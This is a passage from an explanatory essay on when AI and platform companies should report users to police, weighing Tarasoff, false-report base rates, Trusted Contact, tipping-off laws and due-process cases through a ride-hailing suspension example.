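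OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful would be the number of accounts reviewed, the number referred, and the share of referrals that police considered mistaken. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Those counts cover cases in which an authority approached OpenAI, so they don't measure the company's own reviews or referrals.

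Who decides whether to report a user matters as much as how often users are reported. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport that experts in the legal team make the difficult judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Lawyers know the privacy rules, but they also have to protect the company from lawsuits. That duty probably discouraged reporting before Tumbler Ridge, but after 38 lawsuits over an account that OpenAI did not report, it may lead to too much reporting.

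An outside body could reduce that bias. Diab discusses a proposal for an independent digital safety commission that would review worrying cases before the police do. He objects that it would still depend on large-scale monitoring of private conversations. It would, but OpenAI already monitors conversations for this purpose, so the commission would mainly change who decides. More people would read the conversations it received, but that would invade privacy less than a mistaken police visit.

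### Is there a legal duty to report?

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Part of that work is comparatively easy to automate because software can match files against a list of known illegal images. No such list exists for threats, and American law generally allows but does not require communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

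Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

In Canada, the justice minister threatened in February 2026 to legislate unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked Ottawa for nationwide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

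Companies say police would receive too many reports. A YouTube executive told the Southport inquiry that British police would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Few people propose this, and a law limited to credible threats against life would produce far fewer reports, though companies afraid of penalties would probably send doubtful cases as well. Diab expects them to, and would prefer governments, companies, police and clinicians to work together voluntarily on better criteria.

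### What *Tarasoff* required of a therapist

British Columbia's first claim relies on a 1976 California Supreme Court decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

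People normally have no legal duty to control what someone else does, but the court in Tarasoff made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist concludes that a patient seriously threatens another person, or should conclude this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the possible victim, telling the police or doing something else. Calling the police, as someone did in Tarasoff's case, does not always fulfil the duty.

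California later narrowed therapists' liability by statute. Therapists can now be liable only when a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they are protected if they make reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. No public account of the Tumbler Ridge conversations mentions a named target. Unless the chat logs contain one, even a therapist in OpenAI's position might not have been liable under this rule.

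A chatbot company also knows its users differently from how a therapist knows patients. A therapist meets the patient, can ask what a remark meant, has the training to assess the answer, and can change the treatment or try to have the patient admitted to hospital. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger, in a product that millions of people use to write crime stories or complain about their boss. But unlike most therapists, the company may have a verbatim record of months of conversation, including the replies its own product wrote.

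In *Tarasoff*, the therapists' side argued that nobody can reliably predict violence. The judges accepted that prediction is difficult, but noted that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence. British Columbia alleges something similar about OpenAI's reviewers. If the logs and internal messages support the allegation, the company can hardly rely on the general difficulty of spotting dangerous users. It can still argue that it has no special relationship with those users. Sharma notes that no court has yet applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company.

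The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between states could explain part of this result, and chatbot users may react differently. But a user who expects to be reported can easily move to a model running on their own computer, where no company would see the conversation.

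### Eight correct reports and fifty mistaken ones

The main difficulty is that dangerous users are rare. A chatbot might have a million users, ten of whom are planning serious violence. Excellent software might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag only one in a thousand harmless users. That would still be about 1,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to a dangerous person.

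Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they pass on 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, the police receive about eight correct reports (0.9 × 9 = 8.1) and 50 mistaken ones (0.05 × 1,000). Human review raises the share of correct reports from under 1% to about 14%, but six out of seven people the company reports are harmless. About two dangerous users remain unreported, because the software missed one and a reviewer probably missed the other.

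The company can make its reviewers stricter or more cautious. The first and last rows below use equally invented figures for such reviewers.

| Reviewers pass on | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Share correct | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of real cases, 1% of false ones | 5.4 | 10 | 35% | 4.6 |
| 90% of real cases, 5% of false ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 1.9 |
| 95% of real cases, 20% of false ones | 8.6 | 200 | 4% | 1.4 |

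Moving from the first row to the second adds 2.7 correct reports and 40 mistaken ones, or about 15 mistakes for each additional dangerous user reported. Moving from the second to the third adds less than half a correct report and 150 mistaken ones, or more than 300 mistakes for each additional dangerous user reported. So someone can consistently support the first change and oppose the second.

At 58 reports per million users, a service with 100 million users would send the police 5,800 reports, many times what OpenAI says it sends in a quarter. Either OpenAI's criteria are much stricter or far fewer of its users look dangerous, so these rates are not an estimate for ChatGPT.

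If reviewers miss a dangerous user, several people may die, which is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. Fifteen unnecessary visits, or perhaps even 50, could seem acceptable for each dangerous user found if the police could always prevent the attack. If they prevent only one attack in ten, the number of unnecessary visits per prevented attack is ten times as high, at about 150 for the first change and over 3,000 for the second.

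Mistaken reports can also do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. A teenager may get a police record for writing a horror story, and a person without secure immigration status may fear deportation. Some people are likely to be wrongly reported more often than others, since software can misread slang or writing in a second language, and survivors of violence have reason to write about it. Police who receive six false reports for every real one may also start to treat the real one as routine.

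More information would reduce both kinds of error. A reviewer who asks our driver what "pay for this" meant may learn within a minute that the driver wants compensation. The driver could lie, but therapists face the same risk when they question patients. Asking is most useful when the words are ambiguous and there is no sign of immediate danger. If the driver has written that they are sitting outside the passenger's house, the reviewer should call the police before asking.

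### Trusted Contact

Companies can also tell someone other than the police. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adult users of ChatGPT a feature called Trusted Contact, which deals with suicide and self-harm and not with threats to others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

1. The user chooses one adult, such as a friend or relative, and ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role.
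2. The person has a week to accept. If they don't, the feature stays off and the user can choose someone else.
3. If software later detects signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
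5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message contains no details or transcript of the conversation.

The user and the contact both agree in advance, and either can withdraw at any time. OpenAI says that without the warning in the third step, no reviewer reads the conversation and the contact isn't notified. The user therefore knows about the escalation before anyone else does. They may use that time to call the contact themselves, which would be better than an automated message.

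A mistaken alert does comparatively little harm, because it leads a friend to call and ask how things are. It could still embarrass the user, or cause a quarrel if they had been writing a song. The contact has to judge the danger with very little information. A transcript would give them more, but many people would probably not sign up if their friends could read what they had written, so the short message is a reasonable compromise.

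The feature can help only people who turned it on, and a lonely person may have nobody to name as a contact. Others may remove their contact when they most need one. OpenAI describes the feature as a form of support, not an emergency service. OpenAI has not shown how many alerts led to help or how many were mistaken.

Such consent works well because the user and the person at risk are the same. It cannot work the same way for violence, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to nominate a friend who might stop it. A possible victim's safety should not depend on whether the user consented in advance.

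### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT's parental alerts began earlier, in autumn 2025, and involve a different kind of consent. A parent links their account to their teenager's, and the teenager accepts the link. But many teenagers will accept because the parent owns the phone or insists, and teenagers cannot choose another adult instead. Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents may receive an alert in rare cases where the software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, and that the alert includes only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe.

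In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to threats and acts of violence, according to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı*. The founder of Moonshot, which works against online violence and helped develop the change, argues that it gives families a chance to act early. A parent can lock away a gun or find a therapist without creating a police record, so an alert may suit cases that fall short of the threshold for a referral. None of these alerts existed when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account.

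| | Trusted Contact | Parental alert | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient | The user | The parent who links the accounts | OpenAI |
| What it covers | Suicide and self-harm | Acute distress and, since July 2026, violence | Imminent and credible risk to others |
| Does the user get a warning first? | Yes | Not promised | Not promised |
| What the recipient learns | The general reason | What they need to support the teenager | No published limit |

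Parents have legal responsibility for their children, so a company has good reason to tell them things it should not tell an adult's relatives. But some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and an alert about a conversation on abuse or sexuality could put them in more danger, even without a transcript. A parent can also be at risk, as the deaths of the shooter's mother and stepbrother show. A reviewer should check whether the conversation mentions fear of the parent or a threat against the family, and contact a child protection service or the police if it does.

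In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested whether the alerts reached parents. OpenAI objected to the test, and press accounts differ on how many alerts the parents received. Counting missed alerts is not enough, because a system that sent an alert about every sad poem would never miss a crisis, but parents would soon stop reading its messages. A full test would also include harmless conversations and record how long each alert took to arrive.

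### Should the user be told about a report?

OpenAI normally tells a user when it bans them, and the user can appeal. Its description of police referrals doesn't mention any such notice. A harmless user may therefore first learn of a report when the police visit. If the police dismiss the report without contacting the user, the user may never learn of it, even if a record remains.

Warning the user before alerting others can be dangerous. Someone who is about to attack may act sooner, delete evidence or go after the person they believe reported them. In financial crime cases, the law often forbids such warnings for similar reasons. The case for a warning is stronger when the risk is suicide, because it may lead the user to seek help, and Trusted Contact relies on that.

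But the risk usually fades with time, and the reasons for telling the user then become stronger. The user may be able to explain a misunderstanding, ask the police to correct their records, and check whether the company passed on the whole conversation. The dispute over the Brazilian farmer's messages shows why that check matters. A company that never hears from the people it reported by mistake will also struggle to improve its criteria.

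Canadian privacy law contains a version of this rule. An organisation may disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but it must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. A separate exception lets an organisation give the authorities information about suspected crimes on its own initiative, and it does not require the same notice. A company that prefers secrecy can therefore try to rely on the second exception.

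A better arrangement would require the company to tell the user by a set date, such as 30 days after the report, unless the police show a reason to wait. Longer delays should need approval from an independent authority or a court, because both the company and the police may prefer to keep a mistaken report quiet. The company could tell the user what it passed on and to whom, while leaving out anything that would identify a possible victim or someone who had asked for help.

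The possible victim has a claim to be told sooner. If our driver had named the passenger and described a plan, a warning could let the passenger stay with a friend that night, which banning the driver or opening a police file would not. The chatbot company usually cannot find the person threatened and might frighten the wrong person if it tried. It can tell the police what it knows about that person and ask them to consider a warning. It should ask explicitly, because the campus police in Berkeley knew about the threat to Tatiana Tarasoff but she did not.

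## Should everyone affected have a part in the review?

A police warning may keep the passenger safe for a night, but it gives them no say in whether the driver gets the account back. Some political theorists would object, because they hold that people should be able to influence the decisions that affect their interests. Under this "all-affected principle", the review would include the passenger, the driver's family and other drivers as well as the driver.

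### The case for including everyone

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains why a person would want a say in decisions that significantly affect their life. It lets them shape that life together with the people they depend on, and without it they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, argues that decision-makers who do not have to listen to people tend to disregard those people's interests.

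Most theorists have applied the principle to governments, but Fung extends it to companies, charities and public agencies. One objection is that only the state can force people to do things, so only the state owes them a vote. Fung answers that an employer's decision can restrict someone's freedom as much as a law can. Another objection is that citizens can protect themselves from companies by voting for good laws. Fung doubts this is enough now that so many decisions come from multinational firms, contractors and foreign governments.

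He also describes a study in which Schmitz and colleagues asked the leaders of international charities whom they should answer to. The leaders named donors and board members, but also the people their charities help, host governments, staff and the public. They said that in practice they answered mainly to donors and boards.

On this view, the ride-hailing company is wrong to decide alone, because the driver, the family, the passenger and other drivers all have more to lose from a mistake than the analyst who decides.

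### The right to be heard

A much older rule, known by the Latin phrase *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), gives the driver a narrower claim. In 1723 an English court ordered the University of Cambridge to restore the degrees it had taken from the scholar Richard Bentley without hearing him. One judge said that even God had let Adam defend himself before punishing him. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a modern version of the rule, which requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking an individual measure against them.

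A right to be heard lets the driver learn the accusation and answer it before somebody else decides. The all-affected principle can support more, such as a vote on the outcome. But the right to be heard has a companion rule that nobody may judge their own case, which is a reason not to give a vote to the driver or to the passenger whose complaint started the case.

The right to be heard also covers fewer people, because it belongs to the person accused. The driver clearly has it. The family suffers because the driver does, and a court would not normally hear them separately. The passenger would gain the right if the company accused them of lying to get a refund and wanted to close their account. Other drivers have no accusation to answer until the company applies the alcohol rule to them.

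But people without this right can still be witnesses. The passenger knows how the driver behaved, and a spouse may know whether the driver drank at dinner. The analyst can question either of them without giving them control over the result.

### Who is affected?

Read literally, the all-affected principle includes almost everyone. If the suspended driver made 100 trips a week and 10,000 other drivers in the city now share those trips, each of them gains about one trip every two years and so has an interest in the suspension. The driver's landlord, the lender that financed the car, and anyone who crosses a road the driver might use also have an interest in it.

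The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Fung quotes, made the principle look absurd with a story about four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on it. Fung avoids this result by applying the principle only to organisations. That still covers a ride-hailing company, which needs to decide whom to include.

Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), points out that nobody can list the people a decision actually affects until it has been made, and the decision may depend on who took part. In this case, restoring the account would affect future passengers, while not restoring it would affect the family. Goodin prefers to include everyone any possible decision could affect, and he accepts that this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided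 anywhere".

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of showing where to draw the boundary.

Fung thinks a boundary is still possible if it can move. Two neighbouring towns can govern themselves separately as long as neither harms the other. If one builds power plants that send toxic fumes across the border, the other town's residents gain a claim to influence its decisions. He proposes that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected that the principle would need a different group of voters for every decision. Fung accepts this ("Guilty as charged") but notes that many people already divide their attention among national elections,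 unions, school councils and local boards.

Changing who takes part as a company learns who is affected works better for the company's rules than for a single review. Over a few years, the company can notice that its alcohol rule mostly hurts night drivers and start consulting them. But a review may last only two weeks, and the company could spend most of that time finding out who should take part.

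### Testing the limits on the driver's case

Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes this as the best fit if democracy is a way of adding up people's interests. Each of the 10,000 other drivers would then have almost no influence, because each stands to gain so little, though their combined influence could still matter.

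Suppose the driver has 400 units at stake, three family members have 100 each, and the passenger has 50. Another 1,000 drivers who often work near bars have half a unit each because the case may affect how the company applies its rule. The driver gets 32% of the votes, the family 24%, the passenger 4% and the other drivers 40%. If the driver and the family vote together, they have 56% and win, even if the driver was drunk.

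The numbers are invented, but other numbers would lead to the same problem. A review has to establish what happened that evening, and weighting votes by stake gives the most power to the people with the strongest reason to misrepresent it. Proportional influence makes much more sense when the company is choosing a rule, such as whether an account can be closed over a smell alone, because people's interests are what it should weigh in that choice.

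Another proposal is to include only those whom the decision binds. The suspension binds the driver, who can no longer work through the app, but not the passenger or the family. This keeps the group small, but it leaves out a passenger who could be in danger if the company restores the wrong account.

Under Fung's test, the driver qualifies because the loss is deep, and so does a family that lives on the fares. Other drivers qualify because the company's decisions affect them regularly. The passenger is a borderline case. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* instead counts only people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves, which would exclude the landlord and the drivers who gain one trip every two years.

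| | Influence in proportion to stake | Only those the decision binds | Regularly or deeply affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A large share | Included | Included |
| Passenger | A small share | Excluded | Included if they ride often or the trip harmed them badly |
| Family | A large share if it lives on the fares | Excluded | Included if it lives on the fares |
| Other drivers | Very little each, but a lot together | Included for the rule, not for this suspension | Included |

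*Defining the demos* rejects basing participation on who is affected. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only those able to act can have a vote. This excludes some people whose interests are at stake, such as the driver's baby, who depends on the fares but cannot take part in a review. The article suggests limiting what a group may do to others, whoever makes the decision. The company might, for example, be barred from permanently closing an account because of one unconfirmed complaint. That would protect the baby without a hearing, but someone would still have to set the limit.

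Fung also counts more than votes and hearings as influence. Workers can influence their pay by bargaining with their employer or voting for a politician who raises the minimum wage. They also have influence, without doing anything, if generous welfare benefits make it easy to leave a bad job or social norms make employers ashamed to underpay. Similarly, a driver who can switch to another app has some power over how the company treats drivers.

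This makes the principle far less demanding, because Fung requires only one such route for each person. But the principle may then be too easy to satisfy. A company could argue that the family already has influence because its analysts feel sorry for children. Fung recognises that influence must reach some minimum and be fairly shared before it counts as democratic, but he does not say how much is enough or which interests qualify. His principle is therefore a good reason to give drivers and passengers some say over the company's rules, but an analyst cannot use it to decide whom to invite to a review.

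### The case for staff and lawyers only

A company could accept that drivers should help write its rules and still want only its own staff and lawyers to handle each case. Its best arguments for this are about protecting other people as well as the company.

An experienced analyst has read thousands of complaints and knows what a drunk driver's braking looks like in sensor data. A spouse or fellow driver does not, and may win the analyst over with sympathy alone. That is a good reason to let the analyst decide, but the analyst still needs to ask questions, because braking data cannot show who spilled the beer. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) collect lay people's opinions to help predict the harms of an AI system, partly because experts' own biases may limit the harms they think of. Their work is about designing systems, not reviewing single cases, but a driver might also notice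 something an analyst has missed.

Hearings also take time. If the company suspends 1,000 drivers a week and gives each half an hour, it needs 500 hours of staff time, or about 13 full-time employees. Hearing the passenger, a relative and a union official in every case might quadruple that, and innocent drivers would wait longer for an answer. The company can reduce the time needed by accepting short written replies and contacting other people only when they may know something useful. Delay doesn't harm the driver if the account stays open, although it may harm passengers.

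The file contains private information, such as the passenger's name and home address. Lawyers and staff may discuss the company's possible mistakes more frankly when no outsider is listening. If the company shares its lawyers' advice, it could also lose its right to keep that advice out of court. The company can address most of these concerns by giving the driver a summary. The family is a harder case, because the driver may not want them to know about the alleged drinking. Even though the decision affects them, they should take part in the review only if the driver asks.

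Protecting people who complain is probably the best argument for restricted review. A driver who learns that someone smelled alcohol at 9:40 p.m. can guess who it was and may remember where they live. Suppose 40 passengers a month each report a different drunk driver. If fear of being identified stops a quarter of them from reporting, ten drunk drivers a month keep working.

The driver and the passenger do not have to meet, since the analyst can pass on questions. The company can also avoid telling the driver exactly which trip the complaint is about. But a driver who hears only that "a passenger complained last week" may not connect the complaint with the evening someone spilled a beer. In a case like this, the company should at least name the evening and protect the passenger in other ways, such as hiding the address from the driver's trip history and closing the account of anyone who retaliates.

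Drivers may also learn which stories work. If blaming a passenger's spilled beer gets accounts back, drunk drivers will soon use that excuse too. The analyst can check the story with the passenger, and the company can keep the software's thresholds secret. Keeping drivers out of the review wouldn't prevent cheating, because passengers can learn which complaints bring refunds. The accused driver is also the person most likely to expose a false complaint.

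Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the decision. If four members of a seven-person panel vote to restore a driver's account and the driver then kills someone, each of them can blame the others, and the company can say that it only carried out the vote. A named manager cannot shift the blame so easily. Responsibility is therefore a serious objection to sharing the decision with outsiders, but hardly an objection to hearing from them, because the manager still decides.

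### When telling the customer is a crime

In money laundering cases, the law can forbid a company from telling the person affected. Suppose our driver lives in Britain and pays £9,000 in cash tips into a bank account. The bank's software flags the deposits, and an employee reviews them. If the employee suspects money laundering, the bank must send a report to the National Crime Agency. Telling the driver about the report is called "tipping off".

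Section 333A of Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes this an offence for people at banks and other regulated businesses if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. A related offence covers revealing that an investigation is under way or planned. People commit neither offence if they do not know or suspect that what they reveal is likely to prejudice an investigation.

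The EU's ban has no such condition about harm. Under Article 39 of Directive 2015/849, a bank may not tell the customer or other outsiders that it has sent or will send a report, or that anyone is or may be analysing the case for money laundering. National law sets the penalties, so a breach may not be a crime in every country. An EU regulation will replace this ban with a similar one in July 2027.

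The report is secret because a criminal who hears about it can move the money within minutes. But many innocent customers aren't told either. British businesses sent about 860,000 reports in the year to March 2023, far more than the police could turn into prosecutions. When a bank asks for permission to make a suspicious payment, the agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the payment can remain blocked for another 31 days, and a court can add up to 186 more. The customer may hear only that the bank is carrying out checks.

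*Shah v HSBC Private Bank* shows how late an explanation can come. The bank delayed several of Jayesh Shah's payments in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering, and would not tell him why. He claimed the delays had cost him more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that the bank had to prove at trial that its staff had really suspected him. The trial gave him a hearing on the suspicion about five years after the bank had acted on it. The bank proved that the suspicion was real, and he lost in 2012.

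The bank can still hear from the customer before then. The ban covers the report and the investigation, so an employee may ask where the cash came from, as banks routinely do, provided the question does not reveal the report. Our driver could send records of the tips without knowing what depends on them. But the driver would not have had proper notice, and might not bother to reply to what looks like a routine form.

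The bank can sometimes tell the customer something later. When investigators ask a British court to extend the block on a payment, the bank may tell the customer about the application, but nothing else about the case. Once an investigation is over, telling the customer will often no longer prejudice it, so the British offence may not apply. The EU ban has no built-in end date. Neither law requires the bank to say anything even after the danger has passed, so an innocent customer may never find out.

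An independent person can sometimes see evidence that is withheld from the person affected. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, can accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary. In national security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers who see secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally can't discuss it with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must at least be told enough about the allegations to instruct the advocate. If a police force in the EU refuses someone access to their data, the national data protection authority can check the data for them, but it may tell them little more than that it has done so.

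Such an advocate could notice that the bank had confused two customers with the same name. But an advocate who can't ask the driver about the cash is unlikely to find out that it came from tips. Legislators would also have to create the role for suspicion reports, because banks don't normally have such an advocate.

These rules apply to suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, so they don't justify a ride-hailing company keeping an alcohol complaint secret from a driver.

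### Two cases about stopping benefits

The United States Supreme Court has had to decide when a public authority can act against someone before hearing from them. In the late 1960s, New York City could stop someone's welfare payments after seven days' notice. Recipients could send a written statement to a senior official, but they could not speak to that official or question witnesses until the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

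In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare. Recipients were entitled to reasons in advance, a chance to speak in person and question witnesses, and a lawyer if they could get one. The person deciding had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. The majority reasoned that someone without welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting, and will have little energy left to fight the authorities. They also thought written statements were a poor way to judge whether people were telling the truth, especially since many recipients could not write effectively.

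Justice Hugo Black dissented because the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and could seldom get the money back. The majority accepted that hearings would cost more but said the city could reduce the expense by holding them quickly.

Six years later, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that officials could stop disability benefits without first holding a full hearing. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him they had provisionally found him no longer disabled. He replied in writing that they already had enough evidence of his disability, but they stopped his benefits. He could have had a full hearing later, but sued because he wanted one before his benefits ended.

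To decide how much procedure the Constitution required, the Court weighed:

- the private interest that the decision would affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure would get the result wrong, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative work of that safeguard.

The Court found Eldridge's interest weaker than the welfare recipients' because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and he could apply for other help. It also thought a hearing would add less, since most disability decisions rested on doctors' reports rather than on whether a claimant seemed honest. Claimants could already see a summary of the evidence and reply in writing. Hearings for everyone would also be expensive, and people would have a reason to request one just to keep receiving payments.

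The two sides disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Claimants' supporters pointed out that 58.6% of the decisions appealed to a hearing were reversed. The government preferred 3.3%, the share of all terminations reversed at a stage after the first reconsideration. The Court considered neither figure decisive, partly because claimants could send new evidence at any time. It was right to be cautious, because an overturn rate reveals little about the cases that nobody appeals.

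### A suspended driver and a removed comment

Both cases interpret the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds governments and not private companies. A company can still use the three-part test to think about its own procedure. The driver's case falls somewhere between the two judgments.

The driver needs the fares, though perhaps less desperately than a welfare recipient needs food, because the driver may be able to work for another app. But Eldridge would have received all his missed benefits if he had won, while a ride-hailing driver often gets nothing for the lost weeks. The risk of error is closer to that in *Goldberg*, since the decision may depend on whether the analyst believes the story about the beer. If the complaint were only about speeding, sensor data might settle it about as well as a medical report settles a disability claim.

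The public interest here is mainly the safety of passengers. The majority in *Goldberg* noted that authorities may sometimes act before a hearing when the public is in danger, such as by seizing food unfit to eat. So the company has to judge how much danger a delay would cause.

Suppose the company is about to suspend 100 drivers, of whom 90 broke the rules and ten are innocent. Phoning each driver first would cost €10 per call, could be done within a day, and would show that the ten are innocent. Without the calls, the ten would each lose €1,200 before winning their appeals two weeks later. Let x be the average harm that one of the 90 would cause by driving for another day.

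| Procedure | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Suspend now, hear an appeal in two weeks | €12,000 |
| Call first, suspend a day later if necessary | €1,000 + 90x |
| Suspend now, call within a day | About €1,860 |

The last figure is €1,000 for the calls plus about €86 in lost fares for each of the ten innocent drivers. Calling first is cheapest only if x is below about €9.50. It might be that low for drivers who take slightly longer routes to raise the fare, but surely not for people who drive drunk, so the company should suspend our driver at once and call the next day. That still costs less than a sixth as much as the two-week wait. Including the cost of later appeals, which the calculation ignores, would make a quick call look even better.

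The answer is usually different for a removed comment. Suppose software deletes a comment under a restaurant review because it contains an insult. The author loses something, but seldom income, and the site can restore the comment. The software is most likely to be wrong when it misses the context, such as when the author quoted the insult to criticise it. The author can usually explain this in a short written reply.

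Hearing everyone also takes far more moderators than hearing only those who object. A site that removes a million comments a day and spends two minutes on each author would need more than 4,000 full-time moderators. If only one author in 50 objects, it needs about 83. Removing the comment first and hearing those who ask is therefore reasonable in ordinary cases. It is less reasonable when the delay destroys the comment's value, as with a reply to a false rumour on the day before an election.

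In both examples, the three-part test has no obvious place for the other private person. Eldridge's dispute was with the government alone. The passenger and the person insulted in the comment would have to be counted under the "public interest", along with the cost of staff. A company that borrows the test should weigh their interests separately, since a wrong decision can hurt them as badly as it hurts the driver or the author.

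### Is a hearing owed even if it changes nothing?

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw raised a more fundamental objection to the test in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*. He argued that the Court had concentrated on questions of technique and neglected questions of value. Judges can estimate how many errors a hearing would prevent without considering the purpose of hearings.

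Suppose the driver's own dashcam clearly shows them drinking from a bottle of vodka. Someone who values hearings for their results will see no need for one, unless it might change the length of the suspension. Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing for its own sake will want the analyst to call the driver anyway because, on this view, the company should not take away a person's work without speaking to them.

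The results-based view can deny a hearing to people whose cases are unusual. In *Mathews*, the Court said that procedures should fit the general run of cases and not "the rare exceptions". If only one in 200 drivers accused of assault can prove the accusation false, the average benefit of hearing them may be too small to justify the cost. The innocent driver then loses the account because other drivers were guilty. A person who believes that everyone is owed a hearing can object to this without disputing the figures.

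But that belief does not settle how much of a hearing is enough. Calling a driver who is plainly guilty takes ten minutes that an analyst could have spent on a doubtful case, and the driver in that case deserves respect too. The belief also gives clearer support for letting drivers speak than for giving them a share in the decision. The all-affected principle is different, because Fung values influence as part of running one's own life. On that view, even a respectful and accurate review is incomplete if the driver had no influence over the review or the rule behind it.

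The evidence on accuracy and acceptance can't resolve this disagreement. A driver with new facts can correct a mistake, and people often value a chance to speak, but both findings are about the results of taking part. Those who think participation is owed for its own sake would still want it if it had neither effect.

### Who pays while the review continues?

Many practical disputes about hearings are about who bears the cost of delay. After *Goldberg*, the government had to keep paying welfare until it had heard the recipient. After *Mathews*, disabled workers had to manage without benefits while they waited for a hearing and a decision, which the Court acknowledged could take more than a year. It justified this partly by noting that money spent on people who don't qualify may leave less for those who do.

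A ride-hailing company could protect both passengers' safety and drivers' income by paying suspended drivers while it investigates, although it might pass some of the cost on through higher fares or lower pay.

Paying all 100 drivers in the earlier example for two weeks would cost €120,000, and guilty drivers would have a reason to drag out their cases. Paying only the ten who win would cost €12,000. It would also give the company a reason to answer quickly, because each extra day would add about €860 to the cost.

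Such back pay can arrive too late to prevent the worst losses. Eldridge, too, would have received everything he was owed if he had won. But according to Justice William Brennan's dissent, after the benefits stopped, a lender had reportedly foreclosed on the family's home, creditors had taken the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were all sleeping in one bed.

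## How can participation be built into the workflow?

Many losses during a review come from questions the company could have settled before its software suspended anyone, such as who may reopen an account on a Saturday. The procedure below is for a designer at the ride-hailing company, though most of it would also suit a bank or a benefits office.

1. List the people a suspension affects and what each could lose if the decision is wrong.
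2. Choose how far each of them takes part, from being told to sharing the decision.
3. Decide for each type of complaint whether the outcome waits for the review. An unnecessary detour can wait. Suspected drunk driving can't, so the company suspends the driver at once and calls within a day.
4. Write the notices, including one for the person who complained.
5. Open a period for evidence, and start it by showing the driver the record on file.
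6. Appoint a reviewer who can overturn the decision without asking a manager.
7. Give written reasons that answer the driver's main point.
8. Repair the harm. The company reopens the account, pays the lost fares and removes the complaint from the driver's record.
9. Feed the error back. The reviewer logs its cause, an engineer has to respond, and the company looks for other drivers who lost accounts for the same reason.

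The last two steps are connected because if the company leaves a mistaken suspension in its software's training data, the next version will be trained on a record that labels an innocent driver as guilty.

### Who takes part at which stage

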